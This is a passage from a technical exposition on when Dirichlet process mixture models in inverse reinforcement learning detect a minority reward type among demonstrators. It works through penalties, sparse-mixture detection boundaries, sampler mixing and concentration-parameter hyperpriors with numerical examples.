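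The reward cost is about d/2 nats lower than this penalty. The penalty is measured from the log-likelihood of the best-fitting reward function, but D compares the majority's reward with the minority's true one. The best fit's log-likelihood exceeds the true reward's by about half a nat for each weight that the data determine well, because the best fit also fits noise in the sample.

With many demonstrations, the penalty grows like (d/2) log m, a standard result that *Evidence Slopes and Effective Dimension in Singular Linear Models* (2026) derives. Doubling the number of demonstrations then adds about 0.35 nats per weight to the penalty but doubles the evidence against the majority's reward.

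### A numerical case

In the driving example, a minority driver meets about eleven gaps per drive and waits at 73% of them. A single weight represents the advantage of waiting over pulling in, and its true value is 1 for the minority and −1 for the majority. Each gap provides 0.731 × 0.269 = 0.197 units of Fisher information about that weight, so one drive provides 2.16 units and ten drives provide 21.6. With s = 1, the penalty is ½ log(22.6) + ½, or 2.06 nats, and the reward cost is 1.56 nats.

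A realistic reward function has more than one weight. Suppose it has four, each equal to 1 or −1 and each governing a separate kind of choice that drivers face eleven times per drive. The penalty for a new reward function is then 6.2 nats, close to the 6 nats assumed in the running example. If the two types differ in only one weight, a drive still provides about 5 nats of evidence. All four weights must nevertheless be inferred for the new cluster, because Choi and Kim's model draws every weight of a new reward function afresh. If clusters shared the three common weights, the penalty would be three quarters smaller.

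The reward penalty also depends on how many demonstrations the group has. With four weights and s = 1, it is between 2 and 3 nats for a single demonstration and 7.6 nats for twenty. The constant 6 nats used in the running example is therefore too high for a single demonstration and slightly too low for a large group. The partition penalty grows much more over the same range, from 4.6 to 50.5 nats.

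### Wide base measures and long lists of features

An analyst who knows little about people's rewards may want to choose a wide base measure because it rules nothing out. The table shows how this choice affects the reward penalty for ten demonstrations. It assumes that every weight has a true size of 1 and that the demonstrations are as informative about each weight as they are about waiting.

| Number of weights | s = 1 | s = 10 | s = 100 |
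|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 3.3 | 5.6 |
| 4 | 6.2 | 13.4 | 22.6 |
| 6 | 9.4 | 20.1 | 33.9 |
| 16 | 25.0 | 53.5 | 90.3 |

Once the base measure is wide, making it ten times wider adds about 2.3 nats per weight to the penalty for giving the minority its own reward function. With 16 weights and s = 10, this penalty alone exceeds the 50 nats of evidence that ten minority demonstrations provide. The majority's penalty cancels out of the comparison because the majority needs a reward function whether or not the minority forms a separate group. A vague prior on rewards therefore favours absorbing the minority into the majority's group.

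*The Lindley paradox* (2016) describes Bartlett's paradox, in which an infinitely wide prior always favours the smaller model, however badly it fits. Shi, Martens and colleagues (2019) apply this point to clustering in *Low Information Omnibus (LIO) Priors for Dirichlet Process Mixture Models*. They argue that a widely dispersed base measure is in effect highly informative, because it implies that all the data belong together. *Multivariate Functional Data Modeling with Time-varying Clustering* (2019) reports a similar effect in a model of air-pollution data, where small base-measure variances produced more clusters on average and very large ones produced fewer.

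A wide base measure on the weights implies a strong prior on behaviour. In *A note on the evidence and Bayesian Occam's razor*, Murray and Ghahramani (2005) studied logistic models, the two-action case of the softmax, and found that a standard deviation of 10 on each weight put most of the prior probability on weights that make one outcome nearly certain almost everywhere. In the driving example, a base measure with s = 10 gives 62% probability to weights with absolute value above 5, and drivers with such weights make the same choice at more than 99% of gaps. Drivers who wait at 73% of gaps are unusual under this prior, which lowers the marginal likelihood of their cluster.

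Raising the confidence parameter η can widen the base measure without the analyst noticing. Since only the product of η and the reward affects behaviour, standard normal weights with η = 10 are equivalent to weights ten times as large with η = 1. An analyst who raises η to express trust in the demonstrators should reduce s to match, or the posterior will penalize new clusters more heavily.

For a single well-determined weight, the penalty is smallest when s is about as large as the true weight, and narrowing the base measure further increases it. At s = 0.1, a true weight of 1 lies ten standard deviations from the centre and incurs a penalty of nearly 10 nats. Franzolini and Rebaudo derive the distance from the centre beyond which a wider normal base measure gives a smaller penalty. Between s = 1 and s = 10, that distance is about 2.2. A minority with ordinary preferences therefore incurs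 a smaller penalty under the narrower base measure, though the wider one may be better for a minority with extreme preferences.

Shi and colleagues' remedy is to rescale the data, using an expert's rough guesses at the median and 95th percentile, and then choose a base measure whose typical clusters lie near the rescaled data. This step doesn't apply directly to actions such as waiting or pulling in, which have no scale to adjust. But an analyst can still follow their practice of drawing sample components from the prior and inspecting them, by drawing a hundred reward functions from the base measure, solving for the policy each implies, and checking whether the policies look like things people might do.

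Another approach adjusts the two priors together. The posterior weight of a new cluster depends on the product of α and the base measure's density near the cluster's reward, so a larger α can compensate for a wider base measure. In the four-weight case with s = 10, α would have to rise from 1 to about 1,300 to restore the odds to their value at s = 1. Lee, MacEachern and colleagues (2014) developed priors around this idea in *Local-Mass Preserving Prior Distributions for Nonparametric Bayesian Models* and found that clustering was more stable than under traditional priors when the base measure was arbitrarily overdispersed.

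### Which features count

The number of weights in a reward function can overstate its penalty. Choi and Kim's simulated highway has six features: one for collisions, three for lanes and two for speeds. The car is always in exactly one lane, so adding the same amount to all three lane weights changes no choice. The same holds for the two speed weights, so only four independent combinations of weights affect behaviour. If the demonstrations don't constrain a combination, it has zero Fisher information, its fitted value stays at the centre of the base measure, and it adds nothing to the penalty. The highway's penalty is therefore closer to the table's row for four weights than to its row for six. Murray and Ghahramani argue more generally that the number of parameters is not a meaningful measure of complexity.

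Laplace's method describes only one peak of the posterior, so it penalises a diffuse prior too heavily when several different parameter settings fit well, as *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (2022) explains. This often happens in inverse reinforcement learning. In Ramachandran and Amir's example, three quite different rewards explain one policy. If there are three equally large peaks, counting only one overstates the reward penalty by log 3, or 1.1 nats. The 2022 paper also finds that the approximation can heavily penalise models that have many parameters but behave simply.

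Choi and Kim's algorithm avoids the approximation, but the penalty for a separate group still affects it. To propose moving a demonstration to a new cluster, the algorithm draws one reward function from the base measure. If the draw explains the demonstration less well than the current cluster's reward does, the algorithm accepts the move with a probability equal to the ratio of the two likelihoods. With a wide base measure or many relevant features, nearly every draw fits badly, so the demonstration stays in its current cluster.

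### When the dimension of the data grows

Both penalties are modest when a reward function has only a few weights, but one can far outweigh the other if the number of parameters per cluster grows with the length of each observation. In *Escaping the Curse of Dimensionality in Bayesian Model-based Clustering*, Chandra, Canale and Dunson (2020) kept the number of observations fixed and let the number of measurements in each grow without limit. They showed that the posterior can, in the limit, put all its probability on a single cluster, or on a separate cluster for every observation, regardless of the real groups.

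Their theorem compares each partition with the one obtained by merging two of its clusters. The posterior odds of the original partition against the merged one are the prior odds times the ratio of their marginal likelihoods, averaged over the base measure as above. The prior odds don't depend on p, so no clustering prior can offset a likelihood ratio that keeps growing or shrinking as p grows. If the ratio goes to zero for every such pair, everything merges, and if it goes to infinity for every pair, everything separates. The only condition on the clustering prior is that it gives every partition positive probability, as the Dirichlet and Pitman–Yor processes both do.

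Chandra and colleagues show that both outcomes occur in ordinary mixtures of normal distributions. When each cluster has its own covariance matrix, which describes how the measurements vary together, a new cluster adds so many unknowns that the posterior puts everyone in one cluster. When all clusters share a covariance matrix, a new cluster needs only its own mean, and the posterior puts each person in a separate cluster. The proofs assume particular standard priors and mild conditions on the data, such as that the squared length of each observation grows no faster than p. The results hold in the limit as p grows, although they conjecture from their proofs and simulations that the behaviour can appear quickly as p increases.

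*Bayesian Latent Class Regression with Interpretable Binary Profiles* (2025) proves a similar result for yes-or-no data, which are closer to recorded actions. In its example, all observations come from the same group, each variable is a fair coin flip, and the model gives each cluster its own probability for every variable, with a uniform prior on each probability. As the number of variables grows, the posterior puts each observation in its own cluster.

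If two observations are in separate clusters, any pair of values for a variable has probability 1/4. If they share a cluster, the probability is 1/3 when the values agree and 1/6 when they differ. Fair coins agree half the time, so separating the observations raises the log likelihood by an average of 0.059 nats per variable, or 5.9 nats over a hundred variables. If each variable were instead "yes" 90% of the time, the observations would agree on 82% of variables, and merging them would raise it by an average of 0.163 nats per variable. Which option is better depends on how well the prior average describes a typical observation. For fair coins, a new cluster assigns the correct probability before it has seen any data, so sharing data between the observations can't improve its predictions.

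How closely demonstration data resemble the theorem's setting depends on what grows. If the drives get longer while the number of reward weights stays fixed, each extra step adds information about the same weights. The evidence then grows in proportion to length, while the reward penalty grows only with its logarithm. Making the drives in the four-weight case a hundred times longer raises D from about 5 nats to 500, and raises the reward penalty for a group of ten by 9 nats. Demonstrators of different types separate, while those with exactly the same reward stay together because splitting them still carries a penalty. The likelihood ratio therefore moves in different directions for different pairs of clusters, so neither condition of the theorem holds. Real people who only roughly share a type may still separate once their demonstrations are long enough.

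High-dimensional states alone don't cause the problem either. The environment's dynamics cancel between clusters, as they do in D, and a robot with a hundred sensors can still have a reward function with four weights.

The theorem becomes more relevant when the number of reward weights grows with the data. Choi and Kim note that an analyst can give every state–action pair its own weight. Their grid of 64 cells with four possible moves would then have 256 weights, and a 40-step demonstration can visit at most 40 of the pairs. If longer demonstrations keep reaching states with new weights, the data never determine any weight well, and both the evidence and the penalty for a separate reward function grow in proportion to length. The posterior can then drift towards either extreme, depending on which grows faster. Theorem 1 would cover such a model if someone showed that its likelihood ratios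 behave as required, but the results for normal mixtures don't transfer to softmax choices.

Chandra and colleagues address the problem by clustering on a small number of hidden variables that summarise each observation. A reward function with a few well-chosen features does a similar job for demonstrations. Chandra and colleagues tested their method on measurements of 7,666 genes in 531 cells of seven known types. Its groups agreed closely with the true types, scoring 0.977 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but it found 12 clusters, several of them tiny fragments of a single type. *Vertical Consensus Inference for High-Dimensional Random Partition* (2026) still treats the collapse into one cluster or n clusters as an open problem, and combines results from subsets of the dimensions to get around it.

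## How many demonstrations are enough

The posterior favours a separate cluster for m minority demonstrations when their evidence against the majority's reward exceeds the two costs of separating them:

m × D > partition cost + reward cost.

The evidence grows in proportion to m, while both penalties grow more slowly. A group that is absorbed when small therefore becomes separate once it is large enough and stays separate as it grows.

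### Six in a hundred

With N = 100, α = 1, D = 5 and a reward cost of 6, the figures in nats are:

| Minority size m | Evidence | Partition cost | Reward cost | Net support for separating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4.6 | 6 | −5.6 |
| 2 | 10 | 9.2 | 6 | −5.2 |
| 4 | 20 | 16.5 | 6 | −2.5 |
| 5 | 25 | 19.7 | 6 | −0.7 |
| 6 | 30 | 22.6 | 6 | +1.4 |
| 10 | 50 | 32.7 | 6 | +11.3 |

Six demonstrations are barely enough. The odds in favor of separating them are about 4 to 1, compared with roughly 80,000 to 1 for a group of ten.

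The number of demonstrations needed to detect the minority depends strongly on D, the information in each demonstration. The minority needs two demonstrations at D = 10 and 26 at D = 2.5. Two long drives can therefore be enough where six drives half as long would be needed, with a third less recording in total.

The example supports only an approximate answer of about six demonstrations, because it assumes that learning a group's reward takes a fixed 6 nats. With the four-weight reward function from the previous section, learning the reward of a group of five takes about 4.9 nats, and five demonstrations would suffice.

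### Larger data sets

Repeating the calculation for larger values of N gives these thresholds:

| Demonstrations in total | D = 2.5 | D = 5 | D = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 26 (26%) | 6 (6%) | 2 (2%) |
| 1,000 | 208 (21%) | 24 (2.4%) | 2 (0.2%) |
| 10,000 | 2,012 (20%) | 189 (1.9%) | 5 (0.05%) |

At D = 5, increasing the total from 100 demonstrations to 1,000 raises the number required in the group from 6 to 24. The required share falls from 6% to 2.4% because more demonstrations share the fixed penalties. Letting the reward penalty grow with the size of the group has little effect. For the four-weight reward function, the threshold rises from 189 to about 195.

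However large the data set, the minority must make up a minimum share of it to be detected. In a large data set, the partition penalty per minority demonstration settles near log(1/p) + 1, where p is the minority's share, so D must exceed roughly that amount. The smallest detectable share is about 20% at D = 2.5, 1.8% at D = 5 and 0.012% at D = 10. If 1% of drivers belong to the minority and D is 5 nats per drive, the fully merged partition will have a higher posterior probability than the exactly correct one, however many drives the analyst collects.

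### An average, with luck on either side

These thresholds come from comparing two particular partitions, and they assume that each demonstration provides the average amount of evidence. A real group of six may provide more or less than 30 nats. In the driving example, where each gap adds or subtracts 1 nat, six minority drivers who meet eleven gaps each must wait at 48 or more of their 66 gaps to overcome a penalty of 28.6 nats. This happens about 59% of the time. The evidence is sufficient about 90% of the time with ten such drivers and about 96% with twelve. An analyst who wants to be reasonably sure of separating a minority should plan for about twice the nominal threshold.

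When the analyst samples people at random, the number of minority demonstrations varies by chance. A type that makes up 6% of the population supplies an average of six demonstrations in a sample of 100, but five or fewer in about 44% of such samples.

### Detecting a group without knowing its members

With five minority demonstrations, the exact split has a net support of −0.7 nats (see the table above), so it is about half as probable as the merged partition. An analyst who looks only for the most probable partition will report a single type.

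The posterior also includes other partitions with a second cluster. Suppose each of the five demonstrations carries exactly 5 nats. A partition that separates four of them and leaves the fifth with the majority has odds of 0.08 relative to the merged partition, and the five such partitions total 0.40. The ten partitions that separate three add 0.17, and those that separate two or one add another 0.07. Together with the exact split, these partitions have odds of about 1.15 to 1 relative to the merged one.

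A second reward type is now slightly more probable than not, although the merged partition is still the most probable single partition. Each minority demonstration has only about a 44% probability of being in the new cluster. The data therefore support the existence of a second type better than any particular list of its members.

Even when a second type is clearly detected, there is still uncertainty about which demonstrations belong to it. With ten minority demonstrations at exactly 5 nats each, the posterior probability that the second type exists is almost 1, but the correct split receives only about half of the probability. Most of the rest goes to partitions that leave one or two of the ten out of the minority group.

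Summing over partitions removes most of the partition penalty, because detecting a group does not require identifying its members. Some penalty remains because the sum averages the evidence over every possible membership list, and nearly all of those lists fit the data badly. Detection is then a mixture problem, and it needs enough evidence to tell whether all N observations come from one distribution or a few come from another.

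### The sparse-mixture boundary

Statisticians have an exact answer for large samples. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher Criticism for Detecting Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures*, study N independent measurements. Under one hypothesis, every measurement follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Under the other, a small share of them have mean μ instead. To see how rarity trades off against strength, the paper ties both to the sample size:

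- the minority's share is N^(−β), so a larger β means a rarer minority;
- the shift is μ = √(2r log N), so a larger r means a stronger signal.

Here r is a number, not a reward function. The average log-likelihood ratio of a minority measurement is μ²/2, which equals r log N. Setting D = r log N converts the theory to nats per demonstration, where the minority has m = N^(1−β) members.

A boundary that Donoho and Jin take from earlier work by Ingster divides the possible from the impossible. Above it, the best test's two error rates (false alarms and missed minorities) both go to zero as N grows. Below it, they add up to one, which is no better than ignoring the data. Donoho and Jin treat minorities with β above 1/2, and Jin and Ke (2014), in *Rare and Weak effects in Large-Scale Inference*, give the boundary for the full range:

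| Minority size | Range of β | r must exceed | D must exceed, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above √N | below 1/2 | 0 | an amount of order N/m², which shrinks to zero |
| Between N^(1/4) and √N | 1/2 to 3/4 | β − 1/2 | log(√N / m) |
| Below N^(1/4) | 3/4 to 1 | (1 − √(1 − β))² | (√(log N) − √(log m))² |

A minority larger than the square root of the sample size shifts the average of the whole data set, so it can be detected even when each demonstration is almost uninformative on its own. Smaller groups do not shift the average noticeably, and the evidence for them is in the unusual measurements.

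Donoho and Jin show that when r is below 1/4, the most informative measurements lie near 2μ, twice as far out as a typical minority member. A measurement there has a log-likelihood ratio of 3D. Few minority members are that far out, but majority members are so much rarer there that even a small surplus is noticeable. For stronger signals, the most informative measurements lie near √(2 log N), about as far out as the most extreme majority measurement.

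The paper's test, higher criticism, looks for this surplus and does not require β or r. It converts each measurement to a p-value, the probability that a majority measurement would be at least as extreme. For each cut-off, it subtracts the expected number of p-values below the cut-off from the actual number and divides the difference by its standard deviation. It then keeps the largest result. The name comes from a story by the statistician John Tukey about a young psychologist who is proud of 11 significant results in 250 tests at the 5% level, until a senior colleague points out that chance alone would produce 12.5. Donoho and Jin prove that their version succeeds everywhere above the boundary.

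### Assignment needs more

Jin and Ke also give the strength at which individual assignment becomes possible. They count each missed minority member and each majority member wrongly placed in the minority as one error. If r is below β, even the best method makes about as many errors as assigning everyone to the majority would. If r is above β, it can find most of the minority. Finding every member without error requires r above (1 + √(1 − β))².

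In nats, the assignment line r = β becomes

D = log(N/m).

A minority can be detected by combining weak evidence from many demonstrations, but assigning demonstrations to it requires a decision about each one. The prior odds are about N/m to 1 against a given demonstration belonging to the minority, and the evidence from that demonstration alone has to overcome them.

Between the detection boundary and the assignment line, an analyst can detect that a minority exists but not identify its members. *Signal Identification for Rare and Weak Features* (2011) reports that the minority's share can still be estimated consistently in this region. A survey of demonstrators could therefore establish that about one in a thousand has different preferences without identifying them.

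The Dirichlet process threshold for an exact split can be set beside these lines. For N = 10,000 and α = 1, the nats required per demonstration are:

| Minority size | Detect the group | Assign most members | Favour the exact split (Dirichlet process) | Assign everyone correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.9 | 8.1 | 11.0 | 16.7 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 6.9 | 8.5 | 20.7 |
| 30 | 1.2 | 5.8 | 7.0 | 23.8 |
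| 100 | near 0 | 4.6 | 5.7 | 26.8 |

The exact-split column closely follows the assignment column. For ten demonstrations, its value is the sum of log(N/m) (6.9 nats), about 1 nat for specifying a whole set of members, and 0.6 nats for each demonstration's share of the reward cost. So the condition m × D > costs is effectively a condition for assignment. Using it as the condition for detection would wrongly rule out many detectable minorities.

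The values in the last column rise with group size because a larger group is more likely to include at least one member who behaves just like the majority. The values in the other columns fall.

### Ten in ten thousand

Ten minority demonstrations among 10,000 are a share of 10,000^(−3/4), so β = 3/4. The detection boundary is r = 1/4, or 2.3 nats per demonstration, and the assignment line is r = 3/4, or 6.9 nats per demonstration.

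Both figures describe the limit of very large samples, and 10,000 is not very large for this theory. At β = 3/4, Donoho and Jin's results imply that a test using only the most extreme measurement does as well in the limit as any other test. A simple version reports a second type if any measurement exceeds √(2 log N), which is 4.29 here. It raises a false alarm in about 8.5% of data sets with no minority. With ten minority demonstrations, it reports a second type only 22% of the time at 2.3 nats each, and 77% of the time at 5 nats each.

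The best rule for assigning individuals does much worse at the same strength. It assigns a measurement to the minority when the evidence exceeds the prior odds of 999 to 1. At 5 nats, on average, it finds 2.7 of the ten members and wrongly includes 0.8 members of the majority. At 6.9 nats, exactly on the assignment line, it finds half of the ten.

Donoho and Jin warn that the sample size needed near the boundary can be enormous. In one calculation, with β = 1/2 and r = 0.05, the signal lies above the boundary, so detection is certain in the limit. Yet the expected value of the statistic at its most informative cut-off is only 1.64 with a million measurements and 2.29 with ten billion, still below the 2.50 that the test requires at that size. A signal must therefore be above the boundary for any method to detect it reliably, but detecting one just above it may take far more data than anyone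 will collect.

### From bell curves to trajectories

Demonstrations are not normally distributed measurements, but *Optimal Detection For Sparse Mixtures* (Cai and Wu, 2018) extends the boundary to general distributions. Its formula is based on a comparison of counts.

Consider an outcome so unusual that a majority demonstration produces something at least as extreme with probability N^(−s). Let γ(s) be the log-likelihood ratio at that outcome, divided by log N. Ignoring factors that grow more slowly than any power of N:

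1. The number of majority demonstrations at that level is about N^(1−s), and it fluctuates by about the square root of that number.
2. The minority is N^γ(s) times as likely to produce the outcome, so its N^(1−β) members contribute about N^(1−β+γ(s)−s) demonstrations.
3. If s is at most 1, the minority is visible when its contribution exceeds the fluctuation. If s is greater than 1, the majority supplies almost nothing at that level, and one minority demonstration is enough.

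Choosing the most favourable s gives the rarest detectable minority:

β\* = 1/2 + max(0, sup over s of [γ(s) − s + min(s, 1)/2]).

For normal measurements γ(s) = 2√(rs) − r, and the formula returns the boundary in the table.

Cai and Wu's theorem covers data that are single numbers. *Statistical Limits of Sparse Mixture Detection* (Kotekal, 2021) allows observations of almost any kind, which could include whole trajectories. Its theorem depends on the observations only through the distribution of the log-likelihood ratio. It replaces γ with a rate function I(t), defined so that a majority observation's log-likelihood ratio reaches t log N with probability about N^(−I(t)).

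In the driving example, the change raises the detection boundary somewhat. Suppose the number of gaps per drive grows in proportion to log N, as the theorem requires of the evidence. For ten minority drives among 10,000, Kotekal's formula then puts the boundary at about 6.3 gaps per drive, or 2.9 nats, compared with 2.3 nats for normal measurements. A drive can't provide more than 1 nat per gap, so the very strong outliers that help most in the normal case are rarer. The assignment line stays at 6.9 nats because the prior odds against membership are the same.

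Kotekal also analyses a version of higher criticism that ranks observations by their likelihood ratio. In general, this ranking requires knowing how both types behave. The driving example requires less, because a larger share of waits is always stronger evidence for the minority, however strong its preference. With many reward weights, an analyst who doesn't know the minority's reward has no such ranking. Laurent, Marteau and Maugis-Rabusseau (2015), in *Multidimensional two-component Gaussian mixtures detection*, study normal measurements in d dimensions when the minority's share and mean are both unknown. The separation needed for detection then depends on d. The reward cost plays a similar role in the Dirichlet process model.

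### When the majority's reward has to be learned too

Donoho and Jin, Cai and Wu, and Kotekal all assume the analyst knows exactly how the majority behaves. A system that learns rewards has to estimate this from the same data. If it places everyone in one cluster, the estimated reward shifts towards the minority's, so it fits the minority's behaviour better than the majority's true reward would.

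*Non-asymptotic detection of two-component mixtures with unknown means* (Laurent, Marteau and Maugis-Rabusseau, 2013) shows that, for normal measurements, a minority larger than √N is harder to detect when the majority's mean is unknown. A shift in the average is evidence of a second group only if that mean is known. Otherwise, the analyst just estimates a different mean, and the remaining evidence is that the data are more spread out than one group's would be. For a minority of m among N observations, the requirement for detection rises from the order of N/m² to √N/m nats per observation. For 1,000 minority members among 10,000, this is a tenfold increase, ignoring constants.

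For minorities smaller than √N, the boundary stays the same because the evidence lies in extreme observations and such a small group barely changes the estimated mean. The paper's test therefore measures the distances between large and small observations, which do not depend on where the centre is.

One of the paper's simulations illustrates this with a single unusual observation. Each data set has 1,000 measurements, and each measurement has a one-in-a-thousand chance of coming from the minority. The test detects a mixture 30% of the time when the means are 4 standard deviations apart (8 nats), 61% at 6 (18 nats) and 65% at 8 (32 nats). The detection rate can hardly rise above that, because about 37% of such data sets contain no minority measurement. A simpler test that uses only the variance reaches 41% at the largest separation.

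In a data set of a hundred demonstrations, a small minority can noticeably shift the single preference fitted to everyone. Suppose 10 of 100 drivers belong to the minority. The shared fit gives a waiting probability of 31.5%, compared with 26.9% for the majority alone. Each minority drive then provides 4.0 nats of evidence against the shared fit instead of 5.1. The majority's drives also fit it slightly worse than their own reward, which adds 5 nats of evidence for splitting. The total evidence for splitting falls from about 51 nats to 45, and the net support for separating the ten drops by roughly half. The same correction raises the threshold in the running example from six demonstrations to seven.

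Merging the groups therefore weakens the evidence that they were merged. This effect grows with the minority's share, so it matters most when the minority is large enough to shift the fitted reward substantially.

### Groups that the sampler does not find

All of these thresholds describe the posterior itself. An algorithm that samples from the posterior may never reach the partitions that the posterior favours.

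Choi and Kim's algorithm moves one demonstration at a time. Suppose it starts with all hundred demonstrations in one cluster, ten of them from the minority. Separating all ten would raise the log posterior by 11.3 nats, but the running example's table shows that moving the first lowers it by 5.6 nats. Moving the second recovers only 0.4 nats, and the log posterior does not exceed its starting value until the sixth has moved.

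The algorithm's steps give an estimate of this barrier. At α = 1, the algorithm proposes a new cluster for a given demonstration one time in a hundred. If one draw in 400 from the base measure fits the minority and the others fit too badly to be accepted, a given minority demonstration leaves its current cluster once in about 40,000 attempts. With ten minority demonstrations, the first one leaves after about 4,000 passes through the data on average.

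Once the first minority demonstration has left to form its own cluster, another typically joins it within a dozen passes. The algorithm often proposes sending the lone demonstration back, but it accepts only about one such proposal in 148, so the new cluster lasts roughly 150 passes. Nearly all of the time is spent waiting for the first departure, and a run of 1,000 passes would probably report a single reward type with no sign of a problem.

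This estimate is probably pessimistic, because the algorithm will accept some draws that fit only moderately well and then adjust each cluster's reward function in small steps along the gradient of the posterior.

Researchers have described the same problem in other mixture models. *Particle Gibbs Split-Merge Sampling for Bayesian Inference in Mixture Models* (2015) explains that a sampler of this kind must pass through a long series of less probable configurations to split or merge large clusters. Similar groups are especially hard to separate, but according to *Bayesian Clustering for Continuous-Time Hidden Markov Models* (2019), samplers may fail to move to a new component even when the components are well separated, because the intermediate state is so improbable.

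The usual remedy is to move many demonstrations at once. Jain and Neal (2004) developed a split–merge procedure for Dirichlet process mixtures that works as follows:

1. Pick two demonstrations at random.
2. If they share a cluster, propose splitting it, with one of the two in each part. If they are in different clusters, propose merging those clusters.
3. For a split, distribute the remaining members between the two parts by a few rounds of ordinary one-at-a-time sampling, restricted to those two parts.
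4. Accept or reject the whole proposal, using a probability that leaves the posterior unchanged.

The sampler then compares the merged state with one in which most of the minority has already moved, so it doesn't have to visit the improbable states in between. Jain and Neal later adapted the procedure to nonconjugate models, in which no formula gives the average over the base measure. Reward learning with a softmax likelihood is one such model. *Speeding up the ordered allocation sampler* (2025) designs split–merge moves for priors beyond the Dirichlet and Pitman–Yor processes.

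Split–merge moves still depend on randomly choosing one demonstration of each type as the first two. A random pair meets this condition 18% of the time when 10 of 100 demonstrations are from the minority, but only about once in 500 attempts when 10 of 10,000 are. The sampler therefore needs many more proposals to find a very rare group, even if each demonstration carries enough information for the posterior to favour separating the group.

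## The concentration parameter and its hyperprior

The threshold of six demonstrations assumes that α is 1. Analysts seldom have a firm reason for any particular value, so most give α a hyperprior and infer it along with the clusters. Inferring α raises the threshold to seven in the running example, because a data set that looks uniform is evidence that α is small.

### A fixed value

Because α enters the prior odds only once, raising it from 1 to 10 reduces the evidence needed by just 2.3 nats, which lowers the threshold from six demonstrations to five.

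| α | Expected clusters among 100 | Minority demonstrations needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.1 | 8 |
| 0.1 | 1.5 | 7 |
| 1 | 5.2 | 6 |
| 10 | 24 | 5 |
| 100 | 70 | 3 |

Increasing α ten-thousandfold lowers the detection threshold by only five demonstrations, and the larger values imply far more groups than most analysts would expect. In a data set of 10,000, raising α from 1 to 10 lowers the threshold only from 189 to 187. By comparison, halving the information per demonstration raises the threshold in the running example from 6 to 26.

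### Learning alpha from the data

With a hyperprior, the prior probability of each partition is an average over α. The group sizes contribute the same factorials at every α, so the odds of a split keep their earlier form, except that an average takes the place of α:

effective α = ∫ α w(α) dα / ∫ w(α) dα, where w(α) = π(α) / [(α + 1)(α + 2) … (α + N − 1)]

and π is the hyperprior's density. This average is the posterior mean of α given that all N demonstrations share one cluster.

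The usual hyperprior is a Gamma(a, b) distribution, with shape a, rate b and mean a/b. Its density is proportional to α^(a−1) e^(−bα). When α is small, the product in the denominator grows roughly like N^α, and dividing by it multiplies the density by e^(−α log N). The result is close to a Gamma(a, b + log N) distribution, so

effective α ≈ a / (b + log N).

For a Gamma(1, 1) hyperprior and N = 100, the formula gives a posterior mean for α of 1/5.6, or 0.18, and numerical integration gives 0.17. This is well below the hyperprior's mean of 1 because a single cluster is strong evidence for a smaller α. A hundred demonstrations form one cluster with prior probability 60% if α is 0.1, but only 1% if α is 1.

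Lowering α from 1 to 0.17 adds 1.7 nats to the penalty for a second cluster. The net support for separating six minority demonstrations falls from +1.4 nats to −0.4. Net support for separating seven is still +1.9 nats, so the detection threshold becomes seven.

The prior penalty for adding a cluster falls as more clusters are found. Under the same hyperprior, the posterior mean of α is about 0.36 given two clusters, 0.56 given three and 1.0 given five. The penalty for the sixth cluster is therefore about 1.7 nats smaller than for the second. As a result, a rare reward type is easier to separate in a population already found to be varied than in one that otherwise looks uniform.

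*Bayesian nonparametric modeling of latent partitions via Stirling-gamma priors* (Zito, Rigon and Dunson, 2023) gives a hyperprior for which this feedback has a simple formula. The Stirling-gamma distribution has parameters a and b and a reference sample size. If that size equals N, the expected number of clusters is a/b. Finding k clusters changes a to a + k and b to b + 1, so the expected number becomes (a + k)/(b + 1). With a = 1 and b = 0.25, the expected number starts at 4 and falls to 1.6 if the data form one cluster or rises to 7.2 if they form eight.

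The feedback also makes it harder for a sampler to leave the merged state. Choi and Kim's algorithm proposes a new cluster for one demonstration in 100 at α = 1, and for about one in 570 at an effective α of 0.17. By the previous section's rough estimate, this raises the average wait for the first of ten minority demonstrations to leave the majority's cluster from 4,000 passes through the data to about 23,000.

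### What happens as the data grow

Ascolani and colleagues studied how a hyperprior on α affects the number of clusters in large samples. They write the ratio of the posterior probability of s clusters to that of t clusters as a product C × R. R contains the group sizes and the marginal likelihoods and does not depend on α. C depends only on α's prior, the sample size and the two cluster counts.

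With a fixed α, C equals α^(s−t) at every sample size. With a hyperprior that behaves like a power of α near zero, C shrinks like 1/(log N)^(s−t), which favours fewer clusters as data accumulate. The effective α of 0.17 is the value of C for t = 1, s = 2 and N = 100.

This shrinkage can make the posterior settle on the true number of clusters, which it fails to do under a fixed α. Ascolani and colleagues prove this for data from finitely many types under strong conditions. Each type must produce observations within a bounded range, as uniform and truncated normal distributions do. The types' centres must also lie further apart than the width of that range, so that no observation could have come from two types.

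Softmax demonstrators never meet the second condition, because every reward function gives every available action some probability. A trajectory typical of the minority could therefore always have come from the majority, and the theorem gives no guarantee for reward learning. However, Ascolani and colleagues say the restriction is there because R is difficult to bound, and they think hyperpriors may help more widely.

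The proof also restricts the hyperprior. In a worked case with one uniform type, a Gamma hyperprior must have a rate of at least 38, which at shape 1 means a prior mean below 0.03. Gamma(1, 1) is far outside that range, but a uniform distribution on any bounded interval starting at zero qualifies. These conditions are sufficient, but nobody has shown that they are necessary.

Ascolani and colleagues show that whenever the posterior concentrates on the true number of clusters, α's posterior converges to zero. This makes rare types only slightly harder to detect. The effective α under Gamma(1, 1) is 0.17 at a hundred demonstrations, 0.095 at ten thousand and 0.066 at a million, so the extra penalty for a second cluster rises by only 1 nat over that range. At N = 10,000 and D = 5, the hyperprior raises the threshold from 189 demonstrations to 192.

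The slow decline also means that any benefit appears only in very large samples. Zito and colleagues simulated up to 20,000 observations from a single normal distribution. When they fixed α at 1, the posterior probability of one cluster fell towards zero. Under a Gamma(2, 4) hyperprior it stayed roughly constant, and under Stirling-gamma hyperpriors it rose but remained far from 1. They expect a simulation would need millions of observations to show convergence.

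A hyperprior does not have this effect in every clustering model. *Consistent Bayesian Spatial Domain Partitioning Using Predictive Spanning Tree Methods* (2025) examines a spatial model in which the factor corresponding to C does not depend on the sample size. In that model, the analyst has to make the parameter itself shrink as the sample size grows.

### A minority with a fixed share

Ascolani and colleagues also prove that the posterior probability of having fewer clusters than true types goes to zero as the data grow, which is more reassuring when the minority is real. This result does not require complete separation, and it covers normal distributions as well as bounded ones.

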